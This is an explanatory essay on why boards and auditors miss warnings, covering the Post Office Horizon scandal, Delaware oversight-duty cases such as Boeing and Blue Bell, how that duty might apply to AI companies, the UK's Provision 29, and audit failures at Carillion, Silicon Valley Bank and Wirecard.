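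Between 1999 and 2015, more than 700 Post Office branch managers received criminal convictions because the faulty Horizon system made money appear to be missing, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon was prone to errors. By September 30, 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

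The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its findings on the board. The only volume of its final report published so far covers the effect on the victims and redress. In July 2026 its chair said the other five volumes would come out together and were "some months away" (Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Until then, the best evidence is the documents and testimony that the inquiry has released, though witnesses who expect criticism have reasons to present themselves well.

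On September 27, 2011, the Post Office's new chair, Alice Perkins, received an early warning from Angus Grant, an auditor at Ernst & Young. According to BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair was told of IT risks in 2011*, her handwritten note of their meeting records Grant calling Horizon "a real risk for us". Perkins also heard that the Post Office had driven a hard bargain on price and that Fujitsu had cut corners on quality in return. The Post Office was prosecuting subpostmasters based on Horizon's figures at the time, but Perkins told the inquiry that she did not connect the warning with the prosecutions.

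Her explanation is plausible, though the failure it describes harmed the people accused. An auditor's worry about data sounds like a matter for the finance department, and a theft case sounds like one for lawyers. Seeing that the same figures were the evidence in both required no technical knowledge, but someone had to put the two subjects on the agenda together.

Over the next few years the Post Office accumulated a series of reviews that differed greatly in what the reviewers did and in who saw the results.

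| Date | Review | What it involved | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Report by Rod Ismay, a Post Office executive | Set out reasons to trust Horizon | Senior managers |
| July 2013 | Interim report by Second Sight, forensic accountants | Found no system-wide fault so far, but described software defects that had affected 76 branches | The board and the public |
| January 2014 | Draft by a Second Sight director on the security department | Criticised the department, which investigated subpostmasters | The Post Office's top lawyer |
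| May 2014 | Deloitte's review of Horizon | Examined documents without testing what they said | The top lawyer, with a summary for the board |
| June 2014 | Deloitte's board briefing | Answered five questions about the company's legal position | Prepared for the board |
| Early 2016 | Review by the barrister Jonathan Swift | Called for an investigation of changes to branch accounts | The new chairman |
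| From February 2016 | Deloitte's search of all Horizon transactions | Abandoned | Nobody, as it was never finished |

Ismay agreed at the inquiry that he had been "asked to present one side of the coin", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*. The Post Office also considered an independent review at that time but decided against it, partly because Ernst & Young and Deloitte would both have added significant caveats and could have given only limited help in court. But a director would have learned more from those caveats than from another assurance.

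In 2014 the directors did ask for an expert opinion. *Project Zebra*, a paper for the Post Office's risk and compliance committee, records that Deloitte did the work "at the request of the Board". But the terms of reference were based on direction from the company's lawyers. In a summary for the board, Deloitte (2014) described the Post Office as committed to "ensuring and demonstrating" that Horizon was robust. A company trying to demonstrate that its system works is likely to ask different questions from one trying to find out whether it does.

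In a progress report that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published, Deloitte called its work a "desktop review" and warned that it had not tested whether the Post Office's documents were accurate. It described the client's objective as "comfort" that Horizon was fit for purpose. The full draft, Deloitte's *Horizon* (2014), was for the Post Office's general counsel, its top lawyer, and covered the sources of assurance and the design of certain controls. A well-designed control can still fail in use, so even a favourable review would have been weak evidence that a particular subpostmaster's figures were right.

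Deloitte's *Board Briefing Document* (2014), dated June 4, covered matters that the Post Office considered critical to its legal position. It explained how Fujitsu could change branch accounts, according to the BBC's *Cameron government knew Post Office ditched Horizon IT investigation*. This was the most important fact, because it meant that a shortfall in a branch's figures did not prove that the subpostmaster had caused it. Lyons (2014), the company secretary, forwarded an email that evening, *Deloitte Briefing*, with the briefing attached. Its subject line marked it as strictly confidential and subject to legal privilege, a rule that lets a company keep legal advice secret.

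Swift found the briefing during the 2016 review, which the government had ordered, and concluded that the Post Office had to find out how often Fujitsu had used this ability and why. A director could have asked the same question in June 2014, about 20 months earlier, without knowing anything about software. Tim Parker, who had succeeded Perkins as chairman, told the inquiry that he did not share Swift's review with the other directors, on legal advice. Deloitte began the search that Swift had called for, but the Post Office then dropped it.

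Directors asked more readily about money. In July 2013 one of them, Tim Franklin, wrote of Fujitsu, "I do feel like they have us over a barrel", and hoped that the figures in front of the board were the most it would have to pay. Perkins agreed at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that this reflected the board's view of the supplier over a longer period. The directors knew how much they depended on Fujitsu commercially, but they also depended on it to know what its staff could change in Horizon, which Fujitsu understood better than anyone.

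Directors who cannot judge a technology can still judge an assurance about it. They can ask what the reviewers tested themselves and what they took on trust, who wrote the terms of reference, and which result would have counted as bad news. They can also insist on seeing the reviewers' caveats in full. At the Post Office, truthful answers would have revealed that Deloitte had tested none of the company's assertions and that lawyers had directed the review.

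A system's users are another source of evidence. A subpostmaster accused of theft has an obvious motive to blame the computer, so a single complaint proves little. Many similar complaints from people who have never met are much harder to explain away, and counting them takes no technical skill. A board that oversees an AI model could ask how many unexplained failures users have reported, and who decides which of them are the user's fault.

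## What the law requires of directors

The Post Office's directors could have asked better questions about Horizon without any technical training, but the law does not always oblige directors to ask them. The most developed rules come from Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, where judges have created a duty of oversight. Directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must heed its warnings.

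### Two ways to breach the duty

The duty dates from a 1996 decision about Caremark International, a healthcare company. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, described a claim that directors had failed to monitor their company as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter*. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, sets out the two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

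1. They "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag. In Delaware law, a red flag is a warning clear enough that directors who knowingly ignore it act in bad faith.

Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law comes close to recklessness, is not enough. A director who reads an alarming report, misjudges it and does nothing has probably not breached the duty, but she probably has if she realises from the report that the company is breaking the law and still does nothing. A Delaware company's charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

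Most of these suits end before anyone gives evidence. A failure of oversight harms the company, so the right to sue belongs to it, and its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) only if they allege specific facts suggesting that a majority of the directors could not make that decision fairly. Usually they argue that those directors would probably be liable themselves. Any damages go to the company.

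Shareholders look for these facts in minutes and board papers, which Delaware law lets them inspect. Boeing handed over more than 44,100 documents before the first of its two cases. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was not in those documents. Gaps in the minutes can therefore count against a board, as they did at Blue Bell.

### Why mission-critical risks get closer scrutiny

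Many earlier oversight cases concerned financial wrongdoing. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to food safety, which it considered "mission critical" for the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. A board must oversee such a risk more rigorously than others, because a failure can injure customers and ruin the company.

Even when a risk is mission-critical, shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, but a judge will infer it more readily from gaps in the board's arrangements, such as Blue Bell's lack of a food-safety committee. Zurn did not require boards to have every such arrangement, since directors have wide discretion to design a system that suits their business. But they cannot leave the risk entirely to managers or rely on a regulator in place of their own system. Blue Bell complied with some food-safety rules and the Federal Aviation Administration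 (FAA) had certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but this did not show that either board had its own system for monitoring safety.

A claim that survives the first stage may still fail. The Blue Bell suit went to trial in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) calls it the first Caremark trial, but CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025. The Bloomberg Law article describes a win for Blue Bell's directors as highly probable, even though testimony about the company's reporting system "raised the court's eyebrows".

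### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Judge Morgan Zurn ruled on two suits against Boeing's directors, five years apart, and reached opposite results. The first suit followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down after a false reading from a single sensor.

According to the shareholders' complaint and the board's papers, none of the Boeing board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until its grounding in 2019. The board approved the plane in August 2011, and three people who were present said that no director asked how its larger engines might affect safety. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal body that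 was run by middle managers and had no link to the board.

Boeing's staff had many warnings. One internal analysis found that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would do so within four. In the summer of 2018, an experienced engineer at the 737 MAX factory told the head of the programme that the military had shut down larger operations over far smaller safety problems. The manager replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization".

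After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to the directors, telling them the plane was safe. They first met 25 days after the crash, on an optional call without minutes. By then the FAA had estimated that, unless Boeing changed MCAS, the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own assessment matched the FAA's, but managers did not brief the board on the risk. In late February 2019, two weeks before the second crash, the board decided to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

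Zurn let the claim against the directors go ahead on both grounds. The board had no system for overseeing airplane safety, and even if its general risk processes counted as one, the directors had ignored the first crash, which was a red flag.

Zurn also found direct evidence that directors knew they had fallen short. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. He recalled starting every board meeting at another company with a review of product safety. Another director, David Calhoun, told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. Both statements were false, and Zurn reasoned from this that Calhoun must have known what the board should have done.

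### Boeing after the settlement

The two sides settled in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million, one of the largest derivative settlements ever, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). The settlement also came with reforms, which Zurn (2026) lists in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. They included at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, a chair who was not also chief executive, regular safety reports to the board, and a board committee on aerospace safety, which the directors had already created in August 2019.

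On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug's four bolts to reach faulty rivets in the fuselage, which was supplied by Spirit AeroSystems, and nobody had put the bolts back. None of the workers on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and no one recorded the removal or inspected the work afterwards.

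Three pension funds sued, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. The two opinions describe very different boards:

| | Before the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Before and after the 2024 blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for airplane safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Airplane safety at full board meetings | Not a regular item | Discussed at every meeting |
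| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | Regular updates to the board on the "Speak Up" reporting programme |
| Managers' reports on safety | Occasional and favourable | Regular, covering defects, missing records and untrained staff |
| First meeting after the accident | Optional call, 25 days after the first crash | Committee met within a day |
| Claim against the directors | Allowed to proceed | Dismissed |

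The shareholders argued that the board's reports contained dozens of red flags, not that the board lacked a reporting system. Zurn concluded that the board had received "copious reporting" on manufacturing and compliance risks, and that the directors had not acted in bad faith.

### What counts as a red flag

The shareholders' complaint devoted 95 pages to warnings in the board's papers. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, sort the judge's reasons for rejecting them into four requirements. Under these, a warning is a red flag only if:

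1. it shows a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty;
2. the directors actually saw it;
3. it points to misconduct similar to whatever later caused the harm;
4. it concerns more than the ordinary risks of doing business.

Many of the warnings were about ordinary business risk. The board knew that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and that Spirit was sending it defective parts, but it is not illegal to have new staff or repair defects. Other warnings, such as reports of debris left in aircraft and poor control of tools, concerned safety rules. Zurn set these aside because the shareholders did not allege that these problems had contributed to the blowout.

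Because directors must have seen the warning, much depends on how managers word their reports. In 2022 and 2023, compliance reports to the audit committee mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. A later plea agreement revealed that the FAA had taken many actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts, and a missing removal record was part of what went wrong with the door plug. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about, so the letters did not count as a red flag. The judge did not fault the board for not asking.

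Stamping, by which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step, probably came closest to being a red flag. The reports for 2022 and 2023 ranked manufacturing quality, including stamping, as a high-priority risk. According to the 2023 report, violations had stayed "steady" since 2021 and Boeing's remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn found no red flag here either, because the same reports described training, new tools and a search for root causes, which in her view told the board that managers were working on the problem.

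Zurn agreed with the defendants' brief that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The worry is reasonable. Most alarming reports come to nothing, and the shareholders drew nearly all of their 95 pages from papers a conscientious board would want to receive. If every such paper could later be used as evidence of disloyalty, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer. Judges who know about an accident are also likely to overrate the warnings that came before it, as Fischhoff's students did.

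But under the ruling, a judge asks whether the directors had a working system and paid attention to it, not whether their response was good enough. Zurn quoted an earlier decision, under which claims that "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action necessarily fail". On that approach, a board can hear for two years that a remedy isn't working, accept each new plan from managers, and face little legal risk.

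The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that Boeing's oversight was effective. After the blowout, FAA auditors identified 97 alleged failures to comply with the agency's rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, linked the blowout to "systemic" problems in production.

### Regions Bank: when delay was enough

A 2025 decision about Regions Bank, *Brewer v. Turner*, reached the opposite conclusion on several of these points. According to Yim and colleagues, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that a complaint from a disgruntled former executive could be a red flag, although earlier judges had tended to treat such complaints as mere accusations. McCormick also held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. This second holding suits evidence of danger, which usually builds up in pieces that each look minor.

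The directors of Regions spent a year and a half considering how to end an illegal practice. McCormick found that this delay supported an inference of bad faith, because the board had apparently chosen to wait so that the bank could plan how to replace the revenue it would lose.

That choice probably explains much of the difference from Boeing. Regions' board could have stopped the bank's practice by deciding to, so every month of delay was a decision to keep breaking the law. Boeing's board could not simply decide that thousands of workers would stop stamping steps by mistake, although it could have slowed production until the figures improved. The shareholders attacked Boeing's production targets, but Zurn treated these as business decisions and noted that managers had repeatedly delayed planned increases.

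Yim and colleagues, whose law firm published their analysis as advice to companies, think the Boeing ruling takes a narrower view of directors' liability than other recent decisions. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*, the ruling came while other states were trying to attract companies away from Delaware by arguing that its courts were too hard on directors. But oversight claims still survive, so a board that relied on the Boeing decision alone would be taking a risk. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss such claims in a case about Teligent.

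### Overseeing AI

As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), and there seems to have been no such ruling by early December. How directors' duty of oversight would apply to AI has to be worked out from cases about ice cream, aircraft and banking companies.

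Those cases suggest that the law has a gap for AI. Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, so a serious safety failure in either industry usually breaks a rule. But an AI model can behave dangerously without its developer breaking any law, and a judge might then treat the danger as business risk. According to a 2022 decision that Zurn quoted, no Delaware case had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

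The decisions that Zurn cited also define a red flag differently. One covers signs that a company is violating the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Another requires "legal violations so obvious and material" that disregarding them amounts to bad faith. Suppose an evaluation shows that a developer's new model readily helps users attack computer networks, and the directors see the result and do nothing. That result could be a red flag under the broader definition even if no law applied, but under the narrower one only if one of the new AI statutes had made the conduct illegal.

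Unsettled rules also make bad faith harder to prove. On October 30, 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of the biotechnology company Illumina, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026). The directors had completed an acquisition despite a European Commission order to wait. Their lawyers had advised them that the Commission had no jurisdiction, and Europe's top court later agreed. The judge regarded the directors' decision as a business judgment about an uncertain legal risk. Directors of AI companies will often be able to say that the law was unclear and that they took legal advice.

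The law professor Pierluigi Matera is more optimistic about the existing doctrine. Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is mainly about companies that use AI to watch for trouble, for example by screening payments or sorting employees' complaints. Matera argues that the legal standard stays the same but that directors will have to prove their good faith differently. They need not understand how a model works, but they should know where the company relies on one, who is responsible for it, how staff check its performance, and how problems reach the board. Directors may rely on experts, but they have to review that reliance from time to time.

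Matera's most useful idea is that signs of a fault in the monitoring system can themselves be red flags. Suppose a bank handles 100 suspicious payments each month and its AI system flags 80. Criminals then change their methods, and the system flags only 40. To the directors, suspicious payments seem to have halved, although nothing has improved. They could notice the fault by comparing the system's output with evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as regulators' inquiries or whistle-blowers' complaints. If these rise while the alerts fall, someone should test the system.

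Matera published this argument in March 2026, five months before the second Boeing ruling, and it now looks harder to win with. A report that a monitoring model was missing more cases would probably come with a plan to retrain it, and Zurn gave Boeing's board the benefit of the doubt in a similar situation. The argument is stronger when directors hear that the system is failing and nobody proposes a remedy.

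Managers have an oversight duty too. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* cites a McDonald's decision that officers must oversee the areas they are responsible for. At an AI company, this would cover a head of safety or technology who kept a bad evaluation result from the board. But the claim against a manager also belongs to the company. In both Boeing cases, Zurn dismissed the claims against officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide on them. So directors may have to decide whether to sue the managers who withheld information from them, and they may prefer not to publicize what they didn't know.

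Current lawsuits may not settle any of this. In December 2025 a shareholder of DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising, sued its directors and two executives in a federal court in New York. The claims include breach of fiduciary duty and securities violations (Kaszirer, 2025, *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint*). According to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*, the central allegation is that the company hid from investors its customers' shift to platforms such as Meta and Google, where its technology worked less well. This is mostly a dispute about disclosure. Nielsen has agreed to buy DoubleVerify for cash, according to a notice from the law firm Ademi LLP (2026). The sale could end the suit, because shareholders who have sold their shares usually lose the right to sue on the company's behalf.

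### Provision 29: a yearly declaration

Delaware judges examine a board's oversight after something has gone wrong. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council publishes for listed companies, asks boards to report on it every year. Provision 29 of the Code, revised in 2024, applies to financial years that began on or after January 1, 2026. The board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review at least once a year whether they work. Its annual report should then contain:

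- a description of how the board did this;
- a declaration of whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date;
- a description of any that were not, and of what the company has done or plans to do about them.

Provision 29 requires directors to reach a conclusion about results, which Delaware's duty does not. The Code does not apply to Boeing, an American company, but a board under the Code in the same position would have had to decide whether stamping was a material control and, if so, whether it could call that control effective when violations had not fallen for two years.

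Provision 29 covers operational controls as well as legal compliance, so it can apply to an AI hazard even if no statute mentions it. The council's guidance gives new technologies such as AI as an example of where controls may be material.

The Code has weaknesses. Companies may depart from it if they explain why, and directors who make a careless declaration don't automatically owe anyone damages. The board decides which controls are material, so it can leave out one it would rather not report on. The board also relies on evidence from managers and internal auditors, and that evidence can lose detail on the way up, just as a warning can. Companies whose financial year matches the calendar year will publish their first declarations in 2027, and nobody yet knows how many boards will admit that a control has failed.

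## How external auditors miss warnings

UK directors who declare that their controls work will rely mainly on evidence from their own staff. An external auditor can instead ask the company's bank whether the money is there. Yet employees expose more frauds than auditors do, and EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years while Wirecard reported cash that did not exist.

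### How an audit works

An audit firm goes through roughly six steps each year:

1. It accepts the client, or decides to keep it. The partners ask whether the managers are honest and whether the firm has other ties to the company that would make it reluctant to object.
2. It judges risk. The team looks for the places where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, such as sales recorded too early.
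3. It sets materiality, the size of error that could change a reader's decisions.
4. It tests samples of transactions and some of the company's controls.
5. It confirms important balances with outsiders, such as banks and customers.
6. It forms an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

The early steps of an audit limit what the later ones can find. Auditors often set materiality at about 5% of profit before tax, which would be €10 million for a company that earns €200 million. They also set a threshold below which they treat an error as "clearly trivial". According to *Reward for failure*, a study by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues from the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab, this is generally up to 5% of materiality, or €500,000 here. A positive listeria test costs the company almost nothing on the day it arrives, so it is unlikely to concern the auditor unless someone realises it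 could lead to a recall.

Random sampling finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a company issues 10,000 invoices in a year and 50 of them are false. An auditor who checks 60 at random has a 74% chance of seeing no false ones (0.995^60 ≈ 0.74). If 500 were false, the chance of missing them all would be under 5%. Auditors improve their odds by also picking the largest and most unusual items, but a false invoice may still look genuine if it comes with a false contract and delivery note.

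Auditors confirm balances with outsiders, such as banks, so that they don't have to rely on the client's honesty. This works only if the auditor sends the request and receives the reply directly. If the client or one of its associates passes the reply on, it could be a forgery.

An auditor who cannot get enough evidence does not have to approve the accounts. A clean opinion (formally "unmodified") means the accounts give a fair picture. The auditor can instead give a qualified opinion if there is a particular error or gap in the evidence, an adverse opinion if the accounts as a whole are misleading, or a disclaimer if there is too little evidence to form any view.

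Auditors also tend to start from last year's work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, lists common causes of poor audits in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), including relying too much on the previous year's audit and bias towards what is familiar or confirms the auditor's existing view. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they compared each damaged O-ring with the last one they had accepted.

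### What an auditor promises

A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The standards describe this as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, and they don't give a percentage.

Under ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, a company's managers and directors are mainly responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. Auditors must remain sceptical, consider how managers could have falsified the accounts, and test for signs that managers have overridden the company's controls. A revised version applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2026. It clarifies that the limits of an audit do not reduce the auditor's responsibility and requires auditors of listed companies to report more about the fraud risks they found and how they responded.

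Accounts normally assume that the company will stay in business. Under ISA 570, the auditing standard on going concern, the auditor must judge whether that assumption is appropriate and whether there is a "material uncertainty" about it. If there is, and the managers have disclosed it properly, the auditor adds a going-concern warning, which states that the company may not survive the coming year, but can still give a clean opinion.

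The revised ISA 570 takes effect on the same date as the fraud standard. Auditors will have to consider at least the 12 months after the directors approve the accounts, rather than after the financial year ends, and state their conclusion even when they see no serious doubt. UK auditors have worked under similar rules since a 2019 revision. In the United States, the auditor considers whether there is "substantial doubt" about the company's survival for up to a year after the date of the accounts. If the auditor signs two months after that date, any warning covers only the next ten months.

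### How often auditors warn before a collapse

Brackley and colleagues read the last audit report on each of the 250 largest publicly traded UK companies, by revenue, that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only about a quarter of the reports contained a going-concern warning or a modified opinion.

| Last accounts before the collapse | Companies | Warned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 250 | About 62 | About 25% |
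| Liabilities exceeded assets | 66 | 26 | 39% |
| Liabilities exceeded assets and the company made a loss | 39 | 20 | 51% |
| Liabilities did not exceed assets (by subtraction) | 184 | About 36 | About 20% |

The third row is the most damaging to auditors. Nineteen companies received no warning even though their audited accounts showed that they had lost money and owed more than they owned. The low overall rate of warnings is easier to defend, since 60% of the companies had not reported a loss in their last accounts, and some may have failed because of later events.

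Brackley and colleagues also compared audit firms. Among the Big Four, KPMG had warned 38% of its collapsed clients, Deloitte 36%, PwC 23% and EY 20%. Smaller firms had warned only 17%, which weakens the case that more competition would fix the problem. But KPMG's and Deloitte's clients were in worse condition to begin with, so the ranking is weak evidence of which firm is the most careful.

The study covers only companies that collapsed, so it cannot show how many false alarms a higher rate of warnings would produce. Few companies fail in any one year, so most warnings will be false alarms, as are most alarming reports inside a company. Research on US bankruptcies has generally found that around half of the bankrupt companies or somewhat more had received a warning, and that most companies with a warning survive the following year.

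The accountancy body ICAEW objected that the Sheffield study gave too little attention to company directors and to the government's failure to pass reforms. This is a fair point about who causes collapses, but it does not explain why auditors gave no warning about 19 obviously weak companies.

Thomas Cook, a British travel company, collapsed in September 2019. The FRC's *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Richard Wilson* (2025) reports that EY and its lead partner admitted serious breaches in their 2017 and 2018 audits of the company. The breaches concerned the company's ability to continue as a going concern and the value of its goodwill, the part of the price paid for acquired businesses that exceeds the value of their identifiable assets. The regulator fined EY £6.5 million, reduced to £4.875 million because EY admitted the breaches and settled early.

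### Why a warning is hard to give

A going-concern warning can help cause the failure it describes. Lenders may call in their loans, sometimes because the loan agreement treats such a warning as a default. Suppliers ask for cash in advance, and customers who pay months ahead, such as holidaymakers, go elsewhere.

In an invented example, 100 struggling companies each have a 20% chance of failing, and a warning from their auditors would double that chance. If the auditors say nothing, about 20 companies fail and people ask why nobody warned them. If the auditors warn all 100, about 40 fail, and the owners of the extra 20 can blame the auditors. The 60 that survive may also complain that the warning was wrong. The real effect is hard to measure because companies that receive warnings are already weaker than others. But an auditor who expects even a small effect has a reason to accept the managers'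 rescue plan.

Regulators worry about the effect too. During the pandemic in 2020, UK regulators were looking at how many listed companies would have to issue such warnings and how this might affect share prices, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Tax Research UK's *Auditors are finally going to have to do their jobs* (2020).

The standards do not let an auditor withhold a warning to protect the company. As Brackley and colleagues point out, a warning is not a prediction of failure, so an auditor can properly give one to a company that will probably survive. If auditors gave warnings more readily, each one would alarm lenders less, but no single firm can bring this about, because lenders would still react to the first firm's warnings as strongly as they do now.

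KPMG signed a clean opinion on the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company on February 24, 2023, without a going-concern warning. Two weeks later, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in the accounts, nearly as much as all its equity. The notes to the accounts disclosed this gap, but accounting rules allowed the bank to leave it out of its profits and equity.

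KPMG defended its work by arguing that auditors judge the facts available when they sign, and that it could not have taken account of later events. The speed of the run supports this defence, and a going-concern warning would probably have started a run by itself. But the bank's exposure to rising interest rates and its reliance on large uninsured deposits were visible before the run. If auditors never issue a warning because it would be fatal to the bank, depositors learn nothing from the absence of one.

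### Carillion

Carillion, a British construction and services company, went into liquidation in January 2018. KPMG, its auditor for 19 years, had given the company's 2016 accounts a clean opinion in March 2017. Four months later, Carillion announced that it expected to lose £845 million on its contracts.

Construction accounts depend heavily on judgement, because a company has to estimate a project's final cost while the work is still going on. After Carillion collapsed, KPMG said it believed it had audited the company properly. It later admitted serious failings, including not challenging managers' judgements enough, and in October 2023 the FRC imposed fines of £30 million before discounts.

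The regulator had already fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million, partly because staff had given inspectors false information about its audits of Carillion and another company, Regenersis. KPMG had reported this misconduct itself. According to Brackley and colleagues, the FRC's yearly reviews showed audit quality improving until 2017, and the serious problems emerged only after Carillion failed.

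### Wirecard

Wirecard, which processed card payments, said that it worked through partners in some countries where it had no licence. It said the income from this business went into accounts controlled by a trustee in Singapore, Citadelle Corporate Services. By June 2020 these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion.

*EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (The Irish Times, 2023, reprinting the Financial Times) reports that in March 2016 a director of Citadelle, a trustee for Wirecard, told EY in writing that Citadelle had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015. Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million there. When EY asked Wirecard to clarify, its head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, replied that the trustee had meant "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow, which it did the same day.

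This exchange should have raised EY's suspicion, because an outsider had contradicted the client and then changed its answer after the client offered an explanation that a finance employee later said made no sense to them. EY could have settled the matter by asking OCBC, the Singapore bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money. But according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, EY did not check with OCBC between 2016 and 2018. It relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

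Also in 2016, an EY employee in India wrote a letter warning of fraud at Wirecard. The letter named only one manager in Germany, von Erffa. An EY anti-fraud team began an investigation called Project Ring, but Wirecard refused to let it search von Erffa's email, and nobody formally interviewed him, according to The Irish Times' *Whistleblower warned EY of Wirecard fraud four years before collapse*.

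In 2018 the team nevertheless reported several suspicious findings. Days later Wirecard's second-in-command, Jan Marsalek, ended the investigation. According to the Irish Times' *EY fraud unit found ‘red-flag indicators’ at Wirecard in 2018*, EY's auditors knew of the findings but wrote in an internal note that the letter raised nothing substantial enough to need further work. They then gave the 2017 accounts a clean opinion, stating that Project Ring had "concluded" without evidence of flawed accounting and not mentioning that Marsalek had stopped it.

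An employee noticed something wrong and reported it, specialists took it seriously, and their findings reached the people who could act, but those people didn't understand the findings or act on them. The auditors seem to have asked whether the investigators had proved fraud, when the more useful question for an audit was whether the auditors themselves had enough evidence to rule it out.

In January 2019 the Financial Times raised similar doubts, reporting allegations of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against journalists. EY approved the 2018 accounts that April. In October the newspaper published documents suggesting that Wirecard had inflated its sales, and the company hired KPMG to carry out a special audit.

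KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the money existed. According to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Audit firm EY*, Wirecard's managers had obstructed KPMG's attempts to obtain contracts, account statements and bank confirmations. EY's auditors, worried about how KPMG's draft would look, had written to Wirecard's management and the chair of its supervisory board that reporting only on KPMG's work "carries the danger of misinterpretation", according to City AM's *EY told Wirecard that KPMG audit ‘risked misinterpretation’*.

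By then Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines. In June 2020 the banks there told EY that the account statements it had seen were fake, according to Fortune (2020). EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard collapsed.

EY called the Wirecard fraud "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" that even the most robust audit might not uncover. It had also argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. The deception was elaborate. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai business and has confessed, told a Munich court that he created false bank statements and confirmations for Citadelle to pass on. A Singapore court has convicted the Citadelle director of issuing 13 false confirmation letters covering nearly €1.1 billion, according to Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*.

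But the forged trustee letters could deceive EY only because it accepted confirmations from a trustee instead of getting them directly from the bank. Hansrudi Lenz, an accounting professor at Würzburg, told the Financial Times that auditors need full control over how confirmations reach them. If secrecy laws really prevented EY from contacting the bank, it could have qualified its opinion. KPMG faced the same obstacles in 2020 and reported that it could not confirm the balances. KPMG's task was easier, because Wirecard had hired it to examine the allegations after the newspaper published them. Still, EY had held the trustee's written denial since 2016, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

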